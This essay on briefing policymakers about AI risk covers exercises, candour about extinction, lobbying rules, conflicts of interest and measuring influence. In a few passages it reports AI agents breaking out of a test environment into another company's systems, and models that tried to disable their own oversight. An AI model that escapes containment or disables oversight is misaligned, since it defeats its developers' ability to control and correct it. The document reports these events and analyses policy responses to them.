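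Exercises are good at exposing missing plans, unclear authority and options that rule each other out, but they can't show how likely a crisis is. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI, is based on a full-day exercise in 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. It calls its findings preliminary but urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios because, it says, they are becoming more plausible. Evidence for that claim has to come from outside the exercise.

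The players aren't a sample of the people they portray. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five of the games took place at conferences of effective altruists, many of whom work on AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that teams playing China took safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States. But most players were European or American, so this finding shows how they imagine Chinese leaders. A briefer who presents it as evidence about the Chinese government would mislead the official.

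Games can also serve two purposes that conflict. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an early paper on the same game, gives two aims for it, revealing plausible futures and raising awareness. A designer who wants to raise awareness has reason to make the crisis frightening, and that makes the game less useful for exploring what might happen. Officials should know before they play which purpose the organizer cares about more.

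A vivid exercise can also make players more certain that an AI catastrophe will happen without teaching them anything about how likely it is. People tend to judge an event as more likely if they can easily imagine it, and spending an afternoon managing a simulated catastrophe makes one easy to imagine.

There is little evidence either way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported that players changed their beliefs a great deal, but this was the impression of three facilitators who had also designed the game and written the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They said a separate survey and interview study of players was forthcoming, but no results seem to have appeared. There also appears to be no published before-and-after measurement of what officials learned from RAND's exercises, the Stanford camp or the 2025 exhibition.

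Organizers could easily collect such evidence by asking players ten factual questions before and after an exercise, along with how sure they are of each answer. If the share of correct answers stays at 50 percent while average confidence rises from 55 to 75 percent, the exercise has made the players more overconfident.

Exercise designers could also write two endings and give each to a different group. In one, investigators trace the cyberattack to rogue AI, and in the other, to an ordinary criminal gang. Both groups would estimate the real chance of a rogue AI attack before and after playing. Neither ending contains evidence about that chance, so if estimates rise only in the group with the rogue AI ending, the story persuaded those players.

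## How openly to state the risk of human extinction

A tabletop exercise lets its organizer show officials the worst outcome without claiming that it's likely. In a real meeting, a briefer who privately believes AI could kill everyone has to decide whether to say so. Briefers disagree sharply about this.

Senators heard opposing views at a forum on AI "doomsday scenarios" on 6 December 2023. Bourgon (2023), the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, wrote in his statement that human extinction was the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI with today's understanding. Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, asked the senators to stay "clear-eyed in the face of grandiose, uncertain claims." Other briefers start with nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

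### The case for saying it

Bourgon argued that developers will probably soon build AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks. He said nobody understands these systems well enough to make their goals match people's, so people would lose control of them and extinction would probably follow. He added that the systems of 2023 posed no such threat. He asked for a worldwide agreement not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it's safe, as well as a registry of advanced chips and more money to enforce export controls. A briefer can evidently warn of extinction and also ask for measures a committee could take within a year.

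The weakest step in the argument is the one from losing control of AI to extinction. Bourgon points out that humans have wiped out other species without hostility, because our goals conflicted with theirs. But those species hadn't trained humans and couldn't retrain them. Not knowing how a system works makes the outcome hard to predict, but it doesn't make the worst outcome the most likely. Most of the security practitioners Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed thought extinction was very unlikely.

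The case for candor doesn't depend on Bourgon being right. Nate Soares of MIRI made that case in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), and in the discussion below it he broke it into separate claims, including these:

- Many briefers fear superintelligence but talk about something milder, such as terrorists who use AI to make a virus.
- Officials are often just as willing to hear about the danger the briefer really fears.
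- The milder subject takes up time and confuses officials about what the briefer wants.
- Officials can tell when a visitor is holding something back.
- Briefers mistake their own discomfort for evidence that officials would react badly.

Soares describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. The boldest warning the other guests dared to give was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a bigger worry, and that this could start in as little as three years. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky also asked roughly seven national security professionals to comment on their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

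The story shows that some powerful people will listen to a blunt warning, but not that bluntness persuades doubters, because the official at the dinner was already worried. Most elected officials declined to comment on the book, and the members of Congress who praised it in private wouldn't do so in public.

In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign, argues that persuasion is the easy part because most politicians have never heard of the danger and care about it once someone tells them. He concludes that briefers should simply tell them. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* supports the first point, but only with its author's guess that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. One of Alfour's readers disputed the second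 point, writing that attention and information may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but that a law that costs companies a lot of money requires officials to accept the worldview behind it.

### The case for starting with nearer dangers

Before ControlAI began its campaign, Alfour says, many experts warned him that politicians couldn't hear about extinction, and some recommended discussing "current issues" instead. The likely reasoning is that criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, while nobody has seen an AI system threaten the whole species. Governments also have agencies, laws and budgets for cyberattacks and epidemics. An official who acts on one of these problems can see a result and may trust the briefer more next time. Measures that address current problems, such as independent tests and incident reports, also help against loss of control.

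However, the evidence for a nearer danger isn't always stronger. In a January 2026 essay quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned of a major attack with casualties "potentially in the millions." Nobody has carried out such an attack with AI either. Since July 2026, the strongest example of an AI-driven cyberattack has been the Hugging Face break-in, which is also an example of developers losing control of their systems.

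The measures only partly overlap. A filter that stops a model from helping terrorists won't stop the same model from breaking out of its developer's test environment. An official who hears only about foreign hackers may reasonably conclude that companies at home should build stronger AI faster. Soares also thinks the cautious approach reduces a briefer's credibility, because she will seem odd if she talks about biological weapons for a year and then says that everyone may die.

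The two camps drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to name the threat of extinction and write tougher rules to match. After the veto, one drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that Soares's advice would have made things worse. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken an attempt to prevent extinction for ordinary regulation of a young industry, because the bill did not state that purpose. He admits that the evidence fits both views, and he recalls saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass.

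A year later California enacted SB 53, which does mention loss of control, as Apollo Research notes. Naming the danger didn't stop the law from passing, though SB 53 also demands less of companies than SB 1047 would have.

### The charge that extinction talk misleads officials

Omaar mainly objected to the phrase "God-like AI," which the investor Ian Hogarth had popularized that spring. She argued that using religious language portrays scientists as arrogant and leaves out the benefits of their work. She compared the fear of AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. That did not happen, and stopping physics research as a precaution would have been a mistake.

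The comparison is weaker than it looks, because AI researchers have no equivalent to the physicists' proof that the collider was safe, which was that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth with more energy for billions of years. Omaar still wrote that policymakers will have to contend with the risk, since experts disagree and policymakers can't know who is right. She proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial life, which would define AGI, test for signs of it and prepare a plan for what to do if someone builds it. Her advice therefore conflicts with Bourgon's wording and his proposed worldwide ban, but much less with his requests for testing.

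In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world only as fast as organizations adopt it, which will take decades. They also expect people to keep control of AI through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. On this view, officials who plan around extinction are preparing for the wrong problem, and policies designed for superintelligence, such as letting only a few companies build powerful models, would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

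The July break-in counts somewhat against the argument about slow adoption, because the agents did their damage during a company's own test, before any customer had adopted them. The evidence for the argument about familiar methods is mixed, since Hugging Face locked the agents out but OpenAI's own monitoring hadn't stopped them. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of catastrophe speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether it is zero.

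AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes a harsher version of the charge. It argues that AI companies used distant dangers to make present ones look small and to present themselves as the only people able to control AI. It also says that earlier government documents, including those from 2016, never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. But a 2016 White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, described the fear that machines could leave humans extinct, though it advised that this should have little influence on policy at the time. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are evidence against the idea that distant dangers distract the public, but they didn't test whether ministers with little time spend it on the wrong danger, which is closer to what AlgorithmWatch fears.

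### Why experience hasn't settled it

In 2023, Akash Wasil presented loss of control to congressional staffers as one of several threats from AI, alongside malicious use, without stressing it. He later decided that sudden leaps in AI's abilities, and AI that automates AI research, deserved more emphasis. But he also thought officials had become more willing to hear about them, so emphasizing them in 2023 might still have been a mistake. He didn't try both approaches on similar offices, so his experience can't show which one works better.

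García Martínez won lawmakers' support for a strongly worded statement in her meetings, although people had told ControlAI at the start of its British campaign that lawmakers would never back one. But nobody asked a similar group of lawmakers to back a statement about cyberattacks, which might have won more signatures or led to more action.

### True statements that mislead

In the 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour describe reasoning they had often heard from people worried about AI. These people would like progress toward AGI to stop, but they think that is infeasible, so they argue for something feasible instead. They fear that officials who knew about the extreme belief behind the proposal would take it less seriously, so they keep quiet about the belief while taking care never to say anything false.

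Leahy and Alfour call this lying if it predictably leaves people with false beliefs. One reader objected that they had assumed a rule about communication and then labeled every breach of it a lie. The reader has a point about the word, since a lie is normally a statement the speaker thinks is false. But people can deceive with true statements. If a researcher who mainly fears extinction opens a meeting with "Terrorists could use AI to make a virus," the sentence is true, but the minister will assume this is the researcher's biggest worry because the researcher chose the subject.

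Saying nothing about extinction is easier to defend when the official chose the subject. If a minister asks an expert to explain fraudulent emails, she has no obligation to share her views on extinction. Some briefers also consider biological weapons the most urgent danger, so they aren't hiding anything when they start with that subject.

If a minister asks about a lesser risk, "Is that what worries you most?", a briefer who fears extinction has to say no. In experiments on negotiation published in 2017, Todd Rogers and colleagues found that people who misled others with true statements tended to excuse themselves because they had said nothing false. The people they misled were less forgiving, especially when the misleading statement answered a direct question.

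ControlAI has faced the same charge. Alfour says the group began with short campaigns on several subjects, including deepfakes, partly to start bringing in funding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the deepfakes campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, has responded to a broader accusation, that the group deliberately blurs the issues, by listing public statements its leaders have made about extinction since 2023. The leaders clearly didn't hide their views on extinction, but someone who saw only the deepfakes campaign may still have misunderstood its purpose.

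### Alarms that come too early

If a briefer correctly gives disasters a 10 percent chance, about nine in ten will not happen, and officials may remember those warnings as false alarms. A warning can also look like a false alarm because people acted on it and prevented the disaster. Programmers spent years fixing computers that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided the danger had been imaginary.

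Some evidence from weather forecasting suggests that false alarms do harm. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. But this may not apply to warnings about AI, because people in those areas hear tornado warnings often and soon find out whether a tornado came, while an official may hear about extinction from AI only a few times in a career.

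The record on AI is short. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed a letter calling for a pause. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) noted in March that talk of extinction had since faded. Within six months, members of Congress were proposing shutdown powers and a ban. The alarm of 2023 evidently didn't prevent later concern. But a real incident happened in between, so nobody can tell whether the earlier warnings prepared officials to take it seriously or slowed their response.

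Waiting to mention extinction is also risky, because even a correct warning is useless if it arrives after the decision. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website for their book, Soares and Yudkowsky point out that heads of AI companies expect AI to outperform human researchers within one to four years. They write that neither they nor policymakers know this to be wrong.

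Briefers can limit the damage to trust by saying what they expect to see and when. The official at Soares's dinner thought the danger could start within about three years, or by the end of 2027. Anyone who repeats that estimate should explain beforehand what it would and wouldn't prove if 2027 passed without any sign of the danger. Warnings about nearer harms, such as a biological attack, need the same explanation because those harms may not happen either.

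### Party lines

Some briefers fear that talk of extinction will turn AI into a partisan issue, like climate change, over which Americans split along party lines as their politicians took opposite sides. So far it hasn't. According to lgonza and a co-author, 11 British MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored an amendment on catastrophic AI risk that treats superintelligence as a threat to national security. In the US Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that mentions loss of control.

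People may disagree more about the remedies than about the danger. Soares cites Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would help China win, and J.D. Vance, who said it would protect big companies from new rivals. On the left, Bernie Sanders announced a bill on 3 September 2026 to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He said in a statement from his office that humanity's future must not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs." A Republican who shares his fear of superintelligence might still refuse to support a ban argued for in those terms.

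Miotti says ControlAI limits its message to superintelligence partly because the group doesn't support a coalition against technology in general. A briefer can follow the same rule and describe the danger without assigning blame. That won't prevent polarization if party leaders decide to fight over AI, but it gives members of both parties a message they can repeat.

### What changed in 2026

In February, Alfour wrote that campaigners should put off "practical compromises" until they had informed every politician. By late July, ControlAI was backing such a compromise, the AI Kill Switch Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, lists ControlAI among the act's supporters. The bipartisan bill falls far short of a worldwide ban. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous, and would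 require companies to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

ControlAI says it doesn't support policies, such as a moratorium on data centers, that fail to address the risk of extinction. It could argue that the power to shut down a dangerous model addresses that risk, so its principles may not have changed. But it now supports a measure that someone worried only about cyberattacks could also support. In the same announcement, the Future of Life Institute cited two reasons for the bill: weapons, and models that had tried to disable their own oversight. The camps now disagree less about what Congress could usefully do next, though they still disagree about what to say first.

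### Ten minutes with a cybersecurity minister

Suppose a researcher who fears extinction gets ten minutes with a minister responsible only for cybersecurity. If she uses the time to discuss extinction and a global ban, the minister can at most raise the matter with colleagues. But if she talks only about hackers, the minister won't learn why she finds a security lapse so alarming.

Beall (2025) faced a similar problem at a House hearing on competition with China. He described two races, one between the two countries and one of humanity "against time and our own creation." This connected the danger to the committee's work without disguising it. But he also said that Nobel laureates in physics and computer science "speak in unison" about the danger. There is no Nobel Prize in computer science, and the field's most honored researchers disagree with one another about the danger.

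The researcher could say something like this:

> I study how AI systems escape their developers' control. My greatest fear is that a much more capable system could one day cause human extinction. Many experts think that's very unlikely, and I'm not asking you to settle it today. But an early form of the problem already falls within your area of responsibility. In July, an American company's AI models broke out of a test and into another company's computers. Would you ask your cyber agency two questions? If that happened here, would the company have to tell us? And who could order it to shut the system down?

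This takes less than a minute, and the minister can send both questions without anyone else's approval. It also meets Soares's standard, since he says you can be candid and still tell a senator that the senator needn't agree and that you can work together where your interests overlap. Omaar might dislike the second sentence, but the questions fit her advice to prepare. The rest of the meeting should go to whatever the minister asks about, even if that is ordinary hacking.

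A researcher who considers extinction very unlikely should leave out the second sentence, because it would misrepresent her views. One who does fear extinction takes a risk by including it, since some ministers will dismiss her for it, and nobody has measured how many. But if she leaves it out, an adviser who looks her up afterwards may find her articles on extinction and wonder what else she didn't mention.

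## Conflicts of interest, lobbying rules and democratic legitimacy

An adviser who looks up a researcher after a meeting will also find out who pays her, so it is better if she has already disclosed it.

### What to disclose

A researcher should tell an official who employs her, who funds her work, whether she owns shares in an AI company and which policies she wants.

A researcher's employer might profit from her advice or forbid her to say certain things. Funders have influence even if they never ask for a particular result, because they choose whom to support. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), a comparison of the technology and tobacco industries, describes academics who took positions the industry liked, received industry money, and then published more papers along the same lines without disclosing it. Even if the money changed nobody's mind, it helped one side of the debate publish more.

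A former employee of an AI company may hold shares worth far more than her current salary, and a rule that delays a release could lower their value. Someone with no money at stake can still want a ban, or fear one, so strongly that she leaves out evidence against her view.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a policymaker might have read a prominent 2024 paper on AI policy very differently if it had clearly disclosed some authors' conflicts of interest.

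A disclosure could read like this (the institute and the foundation are invented):

> I work for the Alder Institute, which gets about 60 percent of its money from the Reed Foundation, a supporter of campaigns for stricter AI laws. I worked at OpenAI until 2024 and still own shares in it. I think the government should test the most capable models before release. I'll tell you when I'm giving my opinion, and I can suggest someone who disagrees with me.

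This takes half a minute to say. The researcher should say it before presenting the evidence and include a shorter version on any page they leave behind.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. An official who hears a disclosure therefore still needs a second opinion.

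### When informing becomes lobbying

American law has one test for who must register as a lobbyist and another for how much lobbying a charity may do, so the same meeting can count as lobbying under one and not the other.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid, makes more than one lobbying contact for an employer or client, and spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over any three months. Three months contain about 65 working days, so the threshold is about 13 days. Preparation counts, including research meant for use in the meetings, so a researcher who spends two days preparing for each of seven meetings in that period passes the threshold. Her employer must then register within 45 days, unless it spends, and expects to spend, no more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter.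 A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying.

Conversations with members of Congress, their staff, White House staff and senior political appointees count as lobbying contacts, but those with most career civil servants don't. Two conversations with the same staffer on different days normally count as two contacts.

Many American research institutes are charities, which pay no income tax but can lobby only within limits. By default, lobbying must not be a substantial part of a charity's work. The IRS, the federal tax agency, judges this case by case from the money and time involved, including volunteers' time. Most charities can choose a fixed limit instead, which the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out:

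| Annual spending on the charity's purposes | Share it may spend on lobbying |
|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% |
| Next $500,000 | 15% |
| Next $500,000 | 10% |
| Anything above $1.5 million | 5%, until the total reaches $1 million |

A charity that spends $3 million a year can spend up to $300,000 of it on lobbying. If it spends $340,000, it owes $10,000, a 25 percent tax on the extra $40,000. It can lose its tax exemption if it lobbies too much over four years. Private foundations face stricter rules and pay a tax on lobbying expenditure, though the IRS exempts nonpartisan analysis.

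The federal tax rules in eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* define lobbying for charities that choose the fixed limit. A message to a legislator or staffer is lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and expresses a view on it. Suppose a charity's researcher has found that tests of AI models often miss dangerous abilities, and the House is considering a bill to require better tests.

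| What she gives a House staffer | Is it lobbying? |
|---|---|
| A paper on the missed abilities that takes no view on any bill or proposal | No |
| A letter asking the member to support the bill | Yes |
| A published study that sets out the facts on both sides fully and fairly, then supports the bill | No, because it counts as nonpartisan analysis |
| The same study, ending "Please urge the undecided committee members to vote for it" | Yes |
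| Technical advice that the committee has requested in writing | No |
| A letter supporting the bill, after one member's aide asks for more information | Yes, unless the letter is itself nonpartisan analysis |

Akash Wasil recommended bringing a draft bill to meetings. For a charity, this would normally count as lobbying, even if no member has introduced the bill, because the rules also cover specific proposals that the charity supports. Unsolicited written testimony against a bill would normally count too. But a charity can send an agency detailed wording for a new regulation without using up any of its lobbying limit.

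In the earlier example of a thirty-minute meeting, the letter to the federal testing center wouldn't count against a charity's lobbying limit either, because it doesn't ask for legislation. But requesting the letter could still be a lobbying contact under the registration law, which also covers contact about how the government runs its programs.

Charities may lobby within legal limits. A researcher who supports a bill should tell the staffer so and record the time as lobbying, rather than hide her support to keep the meeting out of the charity's lobbying records.

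Researchers with foreign funding may also fall under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which can apply to people who try to influence American policy or public opinion at the request of a foreign government, company or nonprofit. The act has exemptions for scholarship and for some registered lobbyists, but neither covers everyone. A London institute that sends someone to Washington to promote a bill should consult a lawyer before the first meeting.

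Britain's register of consultant lobbyists is much narrower. It covers people paid to contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of clients. lgonza and a co-author found 12 AI organizations in the register with named lobbying firms, including Meta and Microsoft with three each. The register leaves out companies' own lobbyists and campaign groups that lobby for themselves, such as ControlAI.

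The EU's transparency register lists companies, campaign groups, think tanks and academic bodies that try to influence EU policy. Those registered disclose whom they represent and publish information about their funding. Nobody has to join, but the European Commission's leaders and senior managers normally won't meet lobbyists who haven't registered.

### The Horizon fellows

A fellow who works in a senator's office isn't a lobbyist under these rules, even if an outside group pays her salary. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that more than a dozen such fellows were working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Their salaries came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

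The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Three senators who led on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, was proposing that AI companies should need licenses, and his Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on the company's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would protect these companies from competitors and that talk of distant dangers would draw attention away from present harms such as bias. David Skaggs, who once chaired the board of the Office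 of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from."

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program had no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said that its grant to OpenAI had bought no shares and that rules on the most powerful models would burden the largest companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

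The claim that the fellows served AI companies' financial interests is the weakest part of the case. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it that June. The complaint about openness is stronger. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it expected no particular worldview.

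Politico also described an email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, with a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said the proposal wasn't final. The request still made it harder for opponents to respond to a plan that staffers were already reading.

Other outlets repeated the charge. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" in Washington. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes a party motive unlikely. One reader in an online discussion, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, accused Politico of a history of bad-faith coverage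 but agreed that funders' closeness to AI companies deserved debate.

The program survived the controversy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page recommending the program to donors, says that every fellow who has finished has stayed in policy or public service. This suggests that the fellowship is a lasting source of staff, but it doesn't show whether the fellows favor their funder's priorities. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so anyone checking a researcher's funders should look for both names.

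Stretton proposed that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. That would keep most of these fellows from working on AI, the subject the offices wanted them for. A more practical rule would require the office to name the funder on its website and have a senior aide with no link to the funder check the fellow's drafts. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff.

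### Unequal access

Companies that can meet ministers do not need to place fellows in their offices. lgonza and a co-author found 314 AI-related meetings in the British technology department's official disclosures and counted 8.7 industry voices for every other voice. Google and its AI lab, DeepMind, had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry combined.

If 28 meetings were with people outside industry, a ratio of 8.7 implies about 244 with industry, which leaves about 42 of the 314 unaccounted for. Some meetings may have had several guests, or guests who belonged to neither group.

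The disclosures also omit informal contact and meetings with ministers' special advisers, so the true number is higher and the true ratio is unknown. Meeting companies is part of a technology minister's job, and a count can't show what anyone said or whether it changed a decision. The lack of meetings with ControlAI proves little, because the group mainly approached members of Parliament.

The authors have an interest in the result. Some ControlAI staff founded the authors' group, ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft, and the authors recommend that donors give ControlAI more money. The authors disclose all this. The government's records are public, so a skeptical reader can repeat the count.

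Unequal access doesn't prove that industry controls policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, it isn't capture when a company persuades a minister to fix a badly written rule.

In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts said companies influenced which problems and solutions officials considered. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. Most experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none, whereas in the classic theory of regulatory capture, established companies seek strict rules that keep out rivals. Most didn't think that US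 policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

The counts may be somewhat high because the interviewer showed people a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they might disagree about whether a given policy harms the public.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which companies and governments weaken oversight. One is the movement of people between government and industry, for which the paper gives the example of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral. The researchers found 249 instances of these practices in 100 news articles, most often attempts to shape the debate and to avoid or reinterpret existing laws. They say policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but also say their study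 doesn't measure how common it is. News articles are a poor basis for such an estimate because journalists seldom report uneventful meetings.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analyzed 2,664 written comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from US agencies. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies dominate the information officials receive. However, they counted citations, and a comment that cites many sources can still make a bad argument.

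The British and American findings concern different kinds of influence, but they suggest that outsiders compete better where anyone can submit evidence than where they need an invitation. A minister could reduce the imbalance by reserving time before each major AI decision to hear from people with no stake in AI companies.

### Objections to expert influence

Independent researchers also need to justify their influence. Voters didn't choose them and can't remove them, yet a few specialists may determine which AI laws a government considers.

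Their defenders reply that the official makes the decision and answers to voters for it. But she can take responsibility only if she knows which parts of the advice are evidence and which are preferences, and what Pielke calls stealth advocacy hides that difference.

Researchers can guard against this by putting findings and recommendations under separate headings. While the decision is still open, they should also publish what they give officials, except for details that would help an attacker. This gives opponents a chance to respond, which was difficult with Alstott's proposal.

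A second worry is that a small group of similar people supplies most of the advice. By late 2023 Open Philanthropy had given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It had also given RAND more than $15 million that year and made several grants to the Center for a New American Security. Washington relied on all three for technical expertise. The R Street Institute warns that in new fields, where lawmakers know little at first, advocacy groups can legitimize some ways of describing a problem and sideline others.

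Three institutes with the same large funder are not three fully independent sources, even if each is honest. Still, few people know the subject well, and people with the same funder can disagree. The Georgetown center said it chose its own research and that some of its researchers emphasized present harms. An official can keep a list of advisers with their funders and frequent co-authors, and hear from a well-informed critic before deciding.

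Inviting one expert from each political camp may not be enough. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Furnas and others, which found that only 5 percent of the papers used by congressional committees and think tanks were cited on both sides of the party divide. Two experts who rely on separate research can easily fail to address each other's evidence, so the official should ask both to comment on the same test result or study.

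Finally, an official may want the credibility of a researcher's name more than her advice. A department that has already chosen a policy can consult experts and then announce the policy unchanged. Tran and colleagues describe research by Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies made no accompanying change to the binding text about two thirds of the times they cited a public comment. Love argues that agencies cite comments in this way to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

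That figure doesn't show that two thirds of consultation is a sham. US agencies have to consider comments, and some comments deserve rejection. A published reason for rejecting one also gives courts and opponents something to challenge. But a researcher should find out before agreeing to help which questions are still open, who will decide them and when. She can also set conditions in writing:

> The department may say that I gave evidence. It must get my approval of the wording before saying that I support the policy. I may publish my advice, without confidential information, once the minister has announced the decision.

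If only the details are still open, she can help with those. If nothing is open, she can decline and publish her evidence herself.

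## Judging whether a briefing changed anything

A researcher who has briefed officials will want to know whether it made any difference, and so will whoever paid for her time. Most groups count meetings because that is easy. But a briefing can have four outcomes: a meeting takes place, an official changes their mind, an official does something in public, or a government takes a decision it wouldn't otherwise have taken. In the earlier example of a letter to the federal testing center, they might look like this:

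| Outcome | What the researcher could observe | Why it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | Half an hour with the legislative assistant | The assistant may forget it by evening |
| Changed belief | A month later, the assistant correctly explains what the center can't do | The assistant may have read about it elsewhere |
| Public act | The member sends the letter | The member may have planned to write anyway |
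| Changed decision | The center hires more testers | The center may already have had the money |

Judging the last three requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the briefing. An office that ignored AI in June 2026, was briefed in August and wrote to OpenAI in September may have been responding to the briefing or to news of the Hugging Face break-in. Experimenters deal with this by choosing at random whom to brief, so that the news affects the briefed and unbriefed groups alike.

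### Trials with officials

*How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini, reports the best-known trial. The researchers invited a random half of about 1,800 Brazilian mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that a simple policy, sending taxpayers letters to remind them to pay, works. More than a year later, they asked the municipalities what they were doing. Attending the session had made a municipality 10 percentage points, or about a third, more likely to send the letters. The effect of an invitation was smaller because many invited mayors didn't attend. The results also rely on the municipalities' own reports of their behavior.

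In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Adam Zelizer tested briefings in an American state legislature. Legislators picked at random were offered a briefing on particular bills, and they became more likely to cosponsor those bills. But cosponsoring is a small step for a legislator, and the study covered only one legislature. Zelizer and two colleagues later reported no detectable effect from lobbying in *The Limits of Lobbying: Null Effects from Four Field Experiments in Two State Legislatures*.

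Max Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a hundred congressional offices to a program that connected them with researchers on child and family policy or to a comparison group. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021) reports that offices in the program came to place more value on research for understanding issues, and that the bills they introduced drew on it more. But staff know what researchers like to hear, which may skew their answers, and a bill can cite research without being better or becoming law.

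For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville asked people at development bank workshops to estimate how well an aid program works, showed them new results and asked again. No budget depended on the estimates. Participants changed their estimates more in response to good news than bad, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were.

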